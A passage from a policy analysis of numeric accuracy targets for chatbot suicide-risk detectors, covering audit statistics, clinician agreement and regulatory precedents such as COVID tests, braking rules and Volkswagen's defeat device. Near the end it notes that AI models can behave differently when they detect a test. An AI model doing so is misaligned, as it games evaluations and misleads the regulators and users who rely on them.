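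According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, the 2022 guideline from NICE, the body that advises England's health service, similarly tells clinicians not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE drew strong conclusions from a review that included very little evidence.

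### How accurate does prediction need to be?

*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, 2021) is the economic evaluation mentioned earlier, which found that a predictive value below 1% can be enough to justify follow-up calls. It simulated US primary care patients over their lifetimes. Each patient the tool flagged had an extra appointment and was offered either safety planning with follow-up calls or cognitive behavioural therapy.

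| | Follow-up calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly health-care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed, at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| Share of flagged patients who must go on to attempt suicide | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Three existing models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at 95% specificity. All three were accurate enough for the calls, but only the model with 48% sensitivity was accurate enough for the therapy.

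The required sensitivity also depends on how much a health system will pay for each additional year of life in full health. The table uses a limit of $150,000. At $50,000, a model would need a sensitivity of 57% to justify the cost of the calls, and none of the three models reached that.

Two of the study's assumptions favour prediction. The model includes the money spent on wrongly flagged patients but not harm from stigma, because there were no data on this from primary care. The estimates of how well the treatments work come largely from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt, and people flagged by a computer in a general population might benefit less. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend pilot programmes rather than large-scale use.

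Their conclusion seems to contradict the machine-learning review because the two address different questions. The review assesses whether an algorithm can sort patients reliably enough to decide their care, while Ross and colleagues assess whether acting on its flags does enough good to justify the cost. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* takes the second approach and cites an example from England. OxMIS, a tool that estimates suicide risk in people with severe mental illness, could save money and slightly improve health if clinicians gave extra care to those above a 1% risk.

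Little of this evidence applies directly to chatbots. The machine-learning review excluded studies that measured only suicidal ideation, and most of its algorithms used medical records. Detecting explicit statements is easier than predicting attempts, so a sensitivity of 45% for predicting attempts doesn't justify accepting 45% from a chatbot detector.

The evidence on prediction becomes relevant when an operator treats a user's statement as a forecast of a suicide attempt. A hotline message can help someone who is suffering but would never attempt suicide, so the operator doesn't need to predict an attempt before sending one. A police visit makes sense only if an attempt is likely soon, and clinicians and algorithms predict that poorly.

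### Different thresholds for different responses

On the hypothetical general platform, lowering the threshold from point A to point B adds about 60 false positives for each extra at-risk conversation found. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the platform does when it flags a conversation.

In the four-year study described earlier, about 10 in 3,000 people with near-daily thoughts of death or self-harm died by suicide. Ross and colleagues assume that follow-up calls reduce suicide attempts by 17%. If a hotline message reduced deaths in this group by the same percentage, about 1,800 extra detections would prevent one death, and roughly 106,000 unneeded messages would be sent along the way. A message is probably much less effective than a series of calls. If it had a tenth of the effect, preventing one death would mean sending about a million unneeded messages, which many people would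 still accept.

The same tradeoff looks very different for police visits. Even if the visits prevented all of those deaths, police would visit about 18,000 people with no suicidal thoughts for each death prevented, and another 299 who had such thoughts but would not have died.

A cheap response therefore justifies a low threshold, and a coercive one requires a high threshold. An operator can use both with the same detector, showing a hotline message at point B while sending only the highest-scoring conversations to a reviewer who decides whether to contact anyone. A single legal target would get in the way, as the general platform's million conversations illustrate:

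| Legal target | If the response is a hotline message | If the response is a notice to a parent |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% sensitivity | 950 of 1,000 at-risk conversations get a message, and so do 9,990 harmless ones | Parents receive 9,990 mistaken notices |
| At least half of flags correct | More than 200 of 1,000 at-risk conversations get no message | Parents receive at most about 800 mistaken notices |

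The sensitivity target suits the hotline message, and the predictive-value target suits the notice. Using the sensitivity target for both would produce thousands of mistaken notices, while using the predictive-value target for both would withhold a nearly harmless message from at least a fifth of the people it was meant for. A legislature that wanted numeric targets would therefore have to set one for each response. The target for police visits would have to be based on imminent danger, which no current detector has been shown to measure.

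## Could anyone check that a numeric target had been met?

Suppose a state requires a sensitivity of at least 95%, and a regulator wants to know whether an operator complies. Clinicians read a random sample of the platform's conversations and decide which show suicidal ideation. The regulator counts how many of those the detector flagged. Under the simplest rule, the operator passes if the detector flagged all of them.

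A detector with a sensitivity of exactly 95% catches one case with probability 0.95 and *n* cases in a row with probability 0.95^*n*. For 95% confidence, a detector no better than that should pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The regulator therefore needs 59 confirmed cases without a miss. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 59 cases means reading about 59,000 conversations.

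| Sensitivity to be shown | Cases needed, with no misses | Conversations to read at 0.1% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 80% | 14 | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 29 | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| 95% | 59 | 59,000 | 5,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 299,000 | 29,900 |

A clinician who spent five minutes on each conversation would need about two and a half years of full-time work to review 59,000 conversations, and more than twelve years to review 299,000. The random sample in the Ash audit contained only six true cases, so its confidence interval ran from 54% to 100%.

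The no-miss rule would also often fail good detectors. A detector with a true sensitivity of 99% would miss at least one of 59 cases, and so fail, 45% of the time. If the regulator allowed up to four misses, it would need 181 cases to keep the same confidence. The 99% detector would then pass about 96% of the time, but clinicians would have to read about 181,000 conversations.

These numbers are for a single overall figure. If the law required 95% separately for passive ideation or for teenagers, the regulator would need 59 cases of each.

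### Reading only what a second detector flags

As a shortcut, clinicians can read only the conversations that an auditing model flags and the live detector does not, as they did in the main part of the Ash audit. But they then never see the cases that both systems miss.

On the general platform with 1,000 at-risk conversations, suppose the live detector finds 800. An auditing model screens the rest but finds only 40 of the 200 missed cases, because it often misses the same indirect wording. Clinicians confirm these 840 cases. The live detector found 800 of them, so its measured sensitivity is 95.2% and the operator passes, even though the true sensitivity is 80%.

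Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In it, 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but only 40 of the 400 with a normal scan do.

| | People scanned | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
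|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to everyone with the same scan result gives an estimated 67 of 117 cancers found, or 57%.

The correction works only if someone checks enough of the negatives. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, compared with 87% for one cancer and 100% for none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

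A larger audit of the same kind would not help. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, warns that adding more subjects does not reduce bias. When checking everyone is impractical, the agency suggests checking a random subset, or every case where two tests disagree plus a random sample of the cases where they agree. For a chatbot, the sample of agreements has to include conversations that neither detection system flagged.

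### Sampling more where cases are likely

Stratified sampling reduces the number of conversations clinicians must read without ignoring the unflagged ones. The regulator sorts conversations into groups, or strata, by an auditing model's risk score. Clinicians read a large share of the high-scoring group and a small share of the low-scoring one. The regulator then weights each conversation they read by the number of conversations it represents.

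Suppose the auditing model gives high scores to 10,000 of the platform's million conversations, and these include 900 of the 1,000 at-risk ones.

| Stratum | Conversations | At risk | Read by clinicians | Each one read represents | Cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 10,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 |
| Low score | 990,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 99 | 1 |

Reading 11,000 conversations this way yields about 91 cases, compared with 11 from a purely random sample. But only one of those cases comes from the low-scoring stratum, and it represents 99 conversations. A live detector that caught 88 of the 90 high-scoring cases would have an estimated sensitivity of 98% if it also caught the low-scoring case and 88% if it missed it. That one conversation decides whether the operator passes, and about a third of the time the sample would contain no low-scoring case.

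Pinterest already uses such a method. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates daily how often users see content that breaks its rules. Favouring high-scoring content raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, and weighting removed the resulting bias. In a simulation, favouring it too strongly made the confidence interval almost three times as wide as under the recommended setting. However, estimating how common violations are is easier than estimating how many a detector misses.

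*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested stratified sampling as a way to estimate the sensitivity of a model that finds the few paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. The model's sensitivity was 95.0%. Over 1,000 repeated samples, stratification cut the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

The savings vary a lot. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a related method on six datasets at Amazon. It was about nine times as efficient as random sampling in a test on handwritten digits, but only 1.4 times as efficient in one on credit defaults. If suicide detection fell within that range, the 59,000 conversations would shrink to between 6,600 and 42,000. The saving would probably be small for passive ideation, because an auditing model that scores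 it poorly can't direct clinicians to it.

### Who decides what a true case is?

The discussion so far has assumed that clinicians' judgments are correct. The most direct test of whether clinicians agree with each other about how chatbots handle suicide risk is the validation of VERA-MH, an open-source automated safety test from the mental-health company Spring Health. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the company's clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI-generated users, with three clinicians reading each conversation. They judged whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of AI. Their main rating options were "best practice", "suboptimal" and "high potential for harm".

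The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. All three gave the same rating about 75% of the time. The most common disagreement between two of them was "best practice" versus "high potential for harm".

That is probably close to the best a regulator could expect, because the clinicians shared an employer, had trained on the same scoring guide and received feedback during the study. Everyone on the research team worked for Spring Health and held equity in its parent company.

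In other studies, how much clinicians agree depends heavily on what they have to judge. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much less agreement when three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies.

| Source | What clinicians judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stamatis and colleagues | Whether a conversation contained suicidal ideation or self-harm | 332 of 343 (97%) |
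| Krishnan and colleagues | Severity of Reddit posts, on four levels | 17 or 18 of 20 for each pair of raters |
| Lyu and colleagues | Whether a message called for a crisis resource | 80 of 94 (85%) |
| Lyu and colleagues | Severity of the same messages | 59 of 94 (63%), and 89 of 94 within one level |
| OpenAI | Whether a chatbot's reply was desirable | 71–77% |
| Jafari and colleagues | Safety and quality of a chatbot's reply, on five-point scales | 0.09–0.30, where 1 is perfect and below 0.40 is poor |

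Clinicians agree fairly well on whether a user has expressed suicidal thoughts, less well on how severe the risk is, and often poorly on whether a reply was appropriate. A target for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts is therefore easier to check than a target for appropriate replies.

Adding more raters might not settle the disputes over replies. The three psychiatrists had practised together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, but they still differed in consistent ways. One looked mainly for direct harm, another for whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, and a third for cultural context and an explicit reminder that the chatbot was not a professional. On the scale for professional boundaries, the third gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces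 a standard that no individual psychiatrist holds.

An automated judge would be more consistent. In the VERA-MH study, a language model's ratings agreed with the clinicians' majority view at an alpha of 0.81, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. But the four models identified only 77% to 85% of what the clinicians had rated as highly harmful. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), an automated judge separated clearly risky conversations from clearly safe ones almost perfectly, but its ratings of individual replies correlated only moderately (0.49) with those of 27 clinicians. A judge that misses 15% or more of serious failures can't reliably distinguish a detector that meets a 95% target from one that reaches only 90%.

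### How wrong labels cap the score

When cases are rare, even a tiny rate of wrong labels can make a target impossible to meet. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives a formula for the sensitivity that a study will measure when its reference labels contain errors. For a perfect detector, it reduces to:

measured sensitivity = real cases labelled at risk / (real cases labelled at risk + harmless conversations labelled at risk)

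Suppose clinicians label all one million conversations on the general platform. They recognise all 1,000 real cases but also mislabel one in every 1,000 harmless conversations as at risk, which adds 999 false cases. A perfect detector would flag only the 1,000 real cases, so its sensitivity measured against these labels would be 1,000 / 1,999, or about 50%.

The perfect detector would reach 95% only if the clinicians mislabeled at most one in about 19,000 harmless conversations. On the mental-health app, where 1% of conversations show risk, it could score at most 91% at the original error rate.

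Having a second clinician review every positive label would help. If that clinician confirmed all the real cases and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false ones, about 50 false cases would remain and the cap would rise to 95.2%. This estimate assumes that the false labels come from carelessness, but two clinicians may well label an ambiguous joke about dying the same way.

Clinicians' errors can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. If clinicians and the detector overlook the same coded or indirect messages, those misses are not counted. The FDA guidance notes that two tests can agree and both be wrong. Where there is no accepted reference standard, it tells manufacturers to report "positive percent agreement" and not to call the figure sensitivity.

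Sherwin's formulas can correct a measured sensitivity, but only if the regulator knows how accurate the reference labels are. In one of his examples, a measured sensitivity of 76% becomes 91% under one assumption about the reference labels and 85% under another. A regulator enforcing a 90% target would pass the operator under the first assumption and fail it under the second.

### Test sets, live traffic and model updates

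A prepared test set avoids most of these problems. An expert panel can assemble several hundred at-risk conversations, agree on the labels in advance and run every operator's detector on them. Nobody has to search 59,000 chats for at-risk cases, and because harmless conversations don't make up most of the set, an occasional wrong label has little effect on the result.

The result applies only to the test set. OpenAI's set is deliberately harder than ordinary traffic, and a regulator's could be too simple. VERA-MH's 90 conversations came from only ten user profiles, so they are not the independent cases that the 59-case calculation assumes. None of the profiles was under 18. Clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental-health problems, but found their writing less realistic. The developers had assigned each user a level of openness about suicidal thoughts, and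 the clinicians' ratings matched it only 36.5% of the time. A test meant to include guarded users may therefore contain fewer of them than planned.

A passing result can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 cut poor responses in mental-health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. By late October, the company estimated that further changes had reduced the rate of non-compliant responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. A certificate issued in July would have described a product that most users no longer had by November. These changes were improvements, but an update that made detection worse would also leave the certificate out of date.

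The measuring tools change too. OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and methods are still developing. Pinterest rechecks its labelling model against expert labels after every update because different models vary by more than ten percentage points in how many violations they find. A regulator that read 59,000 of an operator's conversations every quarter would read 236,000 a year.

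### Letting auditors read real conversations

Live checks also require strangers to read private chats. At 0.1% prevalence, clinicians would read about 999 harmless conversations for every at-risk one, and many of the harmless ones could be about illness, relationships or work. Stratified sampling would reduce how many conversations clinicians read, but a larger share would come from the most sensitive ones.

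The Ash audit shows how limited outside access is now. It covered only users who agreed to share their data, and they may differ from other users in how distressed they are or how much they trust the company. Stamatis and colleagues do not estimate how many cases the system missed among the other users. They also withhold the transcripts to protect users' privacy, so outsiders can't check the result by relabeling the conversations. Pinterest publishes its method but keeps the rates for sensitive policies confidential.

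A law could let auditors work inside the operator's systems, with identifying details removed and no copies taken. The operator would still control which conversations the auditors saw, unless the auditors drew the sample themselves.

### What standard tests could settle

Supporters of numeric targets can reply that regulators already deal with imperfect measurements, and they can propose standard test sets, independent laboratories and repeated sampling, which would solve some of these problems. A shared test set makes operators' results comparable, and the FDA guidance allows an expert panel to construct a reference standard where none exists, provided it does so independently of the new test's results. An independent laboratory removes the conflict of interest that arises when a company tests its own product. Repeating the test after each major update catches many changes in performance.

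None of this shows that a detector catches 95% of the real users who express suicidal thoughts. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification. A regulator could realistically enforce a target of "at least 95% on the state's current test set", as long as operators did not tune their products to the test.

Live sampling is better suited to finding very poor detectors. Catching five confirmed cases without a miss is enough to show that a detector's sensitivity is above 50%. At 0.1% prevalence, finding five cases takes about 5,000 random conversations, which a clinician could read in about ten weeks. The check would expose most detectors that miss the majority of at-risk conversations, even if they had scored 95% on the test set.

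## Where has law set numeric accuracy targets, and how were they gamed?

A numeric target would give operators clearer guidance than the phrase "reasonable methods", even if the target applied only to a state's own test set. If a detector had to flag 95% of the at-risk conversations in a test and at most 1% of the harmless ones, engineers could measure how far it fell short and improve it. Under a duty to be reasonable, they have to guess how a court will judge their choices years later, perhaps after a user has died by suicide.

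Numbers also let people compare products. In the DistressBench test, the best model met more than four times as many of the criteria for recognising distress as the worst. An operator could build a companion bot on either model and use the same protocol and referral step. A minimum score would keep the weaker bot off the market until it improved, and a published score would let parents see the difference.

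A numeric target is easy to enforce once somebody has measured the operator's accuracy. The state only has to compare the score with the target, so it doesn't need expert witnesses to argue about what a careful operator would have done. The operator can also choose its own method. It could use a classifier, the chat model or both, as Ash does. A law that prescribed a keyword list or a screening questionnaire would hold operators to that technique even after better ones appeared.

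A legislature that sets a numeric target has to decide openly how many at-risk users a detector may miss. Under a vaguer standard, the operator decides this when it sets the detector's threshold, and usually nobody outside the company knows what it chose.

### COVID-19 tests

Regulators have accepted these arguments for other detectors. In early 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without reviewing them first. In May, after many proved unreliable, the agency began requiring makers to apply for emergency authorisation and published an expected minimum of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. For rapid antigen tests, which detect the virus itself, it asked for at least 80% sensitivity, measured against a laboratory PCR test.

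The National Cancer Institute checked many of the antibody tests on a panel of 30 blood samples with coronavirus antibodies and 80 without. The 80 were certain to be negative because donors gave the blood before the pandemic. Some of them came from people with HIV, so the institute could see whether other antibodies caused false positives.

The panel had only 30 positive samples, and a test had to detect at least 27 of them. A test with a true sensitivity of only 80% would meet that requirement about 12% of the time. But laboratories could run the whole panel quickly, and the FDA also looked at each maker's own data and could revoke an authorisation later.

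The FDA limited both false negatives and false positives, but its figures would not suit a chatbot. If 5% of people have antibodies, about 49% of positive results are correct for a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On the hypothetical general platform, where 0.1% of conversations show risk, a detector with the same error rates would find 900 at-risk conversations per million and wrongly flag 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

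### Automatic braking

In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule for new cars and light trucks on automatic emergency braking, which has to detect a hazard and act within seconds. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car approaching a stopped vehicle to warn the driver and brake by itself without touching it, at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h. When the driver also brakes, the range is 70 to 100 km/h. Other tests use adult and child dummies that stand in the road, cross it or walk along it, sometimes in the dark. The rule sets no percentage, but a car fails if it hits the dummy.

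The rule also limits false positives. A car must drive at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and, in a separate test, between two parked vehicles. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, in either test.

This works because contact is a physical fact, so no expert panel has to judge it. The rule specifies the tyres, the light, the grip of the road, and the steel plate's dimensions and grade of steel. Testers can pick any speed within each range, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test. Manufacturers also may not fit a control that switches the system into a mode that would fail the tests, with a few exceptions, such as for police cars and towing.

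The tests are precise but narrow. They take place on a dry, straight road without rain or fog, so a pass shows little about how a car brakes on a wet bend. The two false-positive tests don't measure how often a car brakes for nothing in ordinary driving. A comparable rule for chatbots would require a detector to ignore one particular joke and one particular plot summary. The tests were also hard to write. Six months after adopting the rule, NHTSA had to correct an error in the scenario with a partly hidden pedestrian (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

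No manufacturer has had to comply yet. The deadline for large manufacturers is September 2029, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal on 24 November 2026 to move it to September 2031. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. A court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

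NHTSA tried to push the technology forward by setting its figures above what most cars could do. That gives manufacturers a reason to improve, but also a reason to ask for more time. A state that required 95% sensitivity for passive suicidal ideation could expect the same request, because no study has shown any detector near that level.

### The UK's minimum standards of accuracy

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is more relevant to chatbots because it covers software that examines what people write and share. It lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a platform to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. Parliament seemed to be asking for error rates, since accredited technology must meet "minimum standards of accuracy" that a government minister approves on Ofcom's advice.

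In December 2024, Ofcom's *Technology Notices Consultation* considered fixed thresholds, such as 95% precision (positive predictive value) and 75% recall (sensitivity), and provisionally rejected them. Ofcom would have to accredit a tool before knowing where a platform would use it, and the right threshold depends partly on whether people check the flags. The minister might also need to set separate figures for each combination of technology, harm and setting. A tool could reach 75% precision on one dataset and much less on another, so a figure that didn't specify the dataset could mislead. Ofcom had requested information from ten developers and found no consensus on what counted as good enough. They differed even on whether they used minimum figures. Ofcom also worried that a threshold might be so high that every tool failed, or so low that poor tools passed.

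Ofcom was more favourable to "benchmarked" thresholds. It or an independent tester would run similar tools on the same data and base the pass mark on their results. The pass mark would rise as the technology improved, without a new decision by the minister. In suicide detection, however, the best tools would pass even if every tool missed most passive ideation.

Ofcom's final advice in May 2026 omitted both kinds of threshold. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that the regulator backed accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing. The draft it sent to the minister, Ofcom's *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), uses numbers to grade evidence. A developer answers questions about its tool and earns five points for robust evidence, one for evidence with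 notable limitations and none otherwise, so one-point answers throughout would earn only 20% of the available points. The developer needs 80% on performance metrics and a lower share on matters such as data quality, bias and security.

The draft requires developers to measure their tool's false positive rate, show that the tool can detect the content and explain why it suits its intended use. It sets no maximum false positive rate and no minimum sensitivity, so a tool that raised many false alarms could pass if its developer had tested it thoroughly and intended it for a system in which people check every flag. The government published the standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

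Some people had asked for a common test. The National Crime Agency suggested testing every tool on the same datasets, including real abuse material, but asked who could legally supply and store them. Ofcom replied in *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) that even with prescribed datasets, it would have no simple way to know whether developers had run the tests honestly. It also knew of no other regulator that had tried to set minimum accuracy standards for such tools.

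Only part of Ofcom's reasoning carries over to chatbots. A state would be regulating a known product with existing users, so it would not have to guess how an unknown platform might use the detector. It would also be dealing with one kind of harm, mostly in text. But it would still need a dataset and an honest test, and it would have to pick a figure without agreement on what counts as good performance.

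| | Antibody tests | Automatic braking | UK content detection (May 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator judges | Results on blood samples | Whether the car hits a dummy or brakes for nothing | The developer's evidence |
| Sample | 30 positive and 80 negative samples | Track runs at speeds picked from set ranges | The developer chooses |
| Limit on misses | At least 90% sensitivity | No contact | None |
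| Limit on false positives | At least 95% specificity | Less than 0.25 g of extra braking, in two scenarios | None, but developers must measure the rate |
| How anyone knows the right answer | Laboratory tests, and blood from before the pandemic | Contact is visible | Human judgement, often about context |

The regulators that set error limits did so where they could establish the right answer without much argument. Ofcom, which had to deal with meaning and context, set no such limits. Suicide detection is closer to Ofcom's problem, although clinicians agree fairly well on whether a user has expressed suicidal thoughts. Their agreement makes it possible to set an error limit on a prepared test set, but an operator could still pass the test without protecting more users.

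### Hospitals, cars and schools

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the best-known study of gamed targets, examines the English health service. In the early 2000s, the government gave hospitals and ambulance services star ratings based largely on a few targets, and managers of failing organisations could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood compared official figures with audits and patient surveys. This method can show that gaming happened, but not how much of the reported improvement was false.

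Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Auditors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times, and recorded times bunched just below eight minutes. Services also decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening. The share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% in some areas to over 50% in others, which differences in health could hardly explain.

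In emergency departments, patients were supposed to wait no more than four hours. Hospitals reported meeting this target for 96% of patients, but in an independent survey only 77% of patients said they had waited four hours or less. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours of entering, because the wait was measured from when they entered. One eye hospital met its target for new appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital estimated that at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result.

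Waiting times fell, and Bevan and Hood accept that part of the improvement may have been real. A target can improve the measured service while harming other, unmeasured services.

Volkswagen gamed emissions tests by fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test from signs such as speed, steering and the length of the drive. The cars ran their full pollution controls only during a test. Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary routes. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that the standard was achievable. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

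*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. It looked for classrooms where test scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where pupils shared improbable runs of identical answers. When Chicago later retested some of the suspected classes under supervision, their scores dropped sharply, while classes that had improved honestly kept their gains.

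Most schools responded within the rules. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Jacob studied Chicago's decision to tie test results to consequences for pupils and schools. Scores on the city's test rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils' scores on a separate state exam, which carried no consequences, did not improve. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, which could remove their scores from the results, and spent less time on subjects that did not count.

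In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese writes that regulators like performance standards because they let firms find the cheapest way to comply, but that there is surprisingly little evidence on how well these standards work in practice. They depend on the regulator being able to specify the result it wants, measure it and keep monitoring it. *The Law of the Test* (2017), by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, applies this to diesel engines. A firm that can choose how to meet a standard can also design its product to pass the test, so in practice the law requires only what the test measures.

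Neither work recommends abandoning performance standards. Emissions tests made new cars cleaner for decades, and it was possible to build a diesel car that met the limit on the road. But the cases show that regulators should expect firms to find ways to pass a test without serving its purpose, and should plan for this before setting a numeric target.

### Passing without detecting more

The easiest way to reach a sensitivity floor is to flag more conversations, whether or not they show risk. The detector at point A finds 800 of the 1,000 at-risk conversations on the general platform. Its operator could reach 95% sensitivity, without making the detector any better at recognising suicidal ideation, by flagging three-quarters of the remaining conversations at random. That would catch 150 of the 200 missed conversations and raise false positives to about 749,500.

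The remedy is to limit both errors, as the FDA did. The legislature then has to justify two figures instead of one, and some useful detectors will narrowly miss them. Developers can also game a limit on false positives by choosing which harmless conversations to test. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 28% of harmless conversations that resemble a crisis and 0.1% of trivial ones, such as requests for a recipe. It would meet a 1% limit on any test set in which no more than about 3% of the harmless conversations resembled a crisis. A regulator would therefore have to set the proportion of each kind, and someone would have to write the harmless examples that resemble a crisis.

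An operator can also narrow the definition of a case, much as ambulance services could decide which calls were life-threatening. The detector in an earlier example caught 98% of explicit expressions but only 84.7% of all true cases, because it missed most passive ones. If its operator classifies remarks about wishing to be dead as "low mood" instead of suicidal ideation, the measured sensitivity rises to 98%, and the users who made those remarks are no longer counted as cases.

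To prevent this, the state can write the definition and have outside clinicians label the cases. It then pays for the labelling and has to settle clinicians' disagreements over ambiguous remarks. A fixed definition may also miss new slang or a private code until the state revises the rule, whereas an operator could update its own definition in a day.

An operator could also exclude people by language. Suppose 90% of at-risk conversations are in English and the detector catches 97% of them, but only half of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 92.3%, which fails a 95% target. If the operator declares that it "supports" detection only in English, it passes with 97%. The chatbot may still answer in Spanish or Tagalog, but users who write in those languages will have the weakest protection. Chicago's schools could similarly remove low-scoring pupils from their results by placing them in special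 education.

A state could require a test in every language the chatbot replies in, with a separate minimum for each. Each language would need at least 59 cases of its own, written and labelled by clinicians who speak it, so ten languages would need at least 590. An operator might also respond by switching off the chatbot in languages with fewer speakers, which would satisfy the law but could leave some users without anyone to tell about a crisis.

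### Preparing for a known test

A public test set lets an operator train its detector on the same conversations used to test it. Even engineers who don't intend to cheat will gradually fit the detector to the test if they check each new version against the same 500 conversations and keep the changes that raise the score. The score then rises while performance on real chats may stay the same, as happened with the younger pupils in Chicago.

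An operator could also do what Volkswagen did and use software that detects when it is being tested. Test conversations might come from new accounts, arrive in quick succession or begin without small talk, and the software could use those signs to switch on a slower, more careful detector. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody programmed them to.

The usual remedy is a secret test that changes each time. Ofcom's *Annexes 11–14* discussed how to reduce the risk that developers had already used the test data and how to update the data over time. The braking rule serves the same purpose with less effort by covering a range of speeds. A manufacturer knows every scenario but can't get by with preparing for only one speed. A chatbot regulator could publish the kinds of user and expression that the test will cover and write new conversations for each round.

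A chatbot test is harder to keep secret than a test on a track. When a regulator sends a conversation to an operator's chatbot, the operator can store the text. Each conversation is therefore secret only until its first use, unless the operator hands over a copy of the whole system for testing elsewhere. If clinicians spent an hour writing and labelling each conversation, a new set of 500 would take one clinician more than 12 weeks of full-time work. Testing all operators on the same day would spread the cost of a set across them, but a state would still have to pay for a new set every round.

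Secrecy also weakens some of the advantages of a numeric target. If the test conversations change each year, a fall from 96% to 94% could mean a worse detector or a harder test. If the state won't show a failing operator the conversations its detector missed, the operator can't check whether they were labeled correctly. The state could release each set of conversations after use and never test with it again, so that operators could challenge the result and researchers could judge the test's quality.

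Measuring ordinary use is the strongest check against software like Volkswagen's. The European Union added emissions tests on real roads, beginning with new models in September 2017. Because conditions vary more on roads than in a laboratory, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides in the road tests. For chatbots, checking ordinary use means reading private conversations, which is laborious and intrudes on users' privacy. An easier and less intrusive safeguard is to require that the tested detector be the one users get, with the same settings, and to send some test conversations through ordinary-looking accounts. The regulator would still have to keep those accounts realistic as operators learn to spot them.

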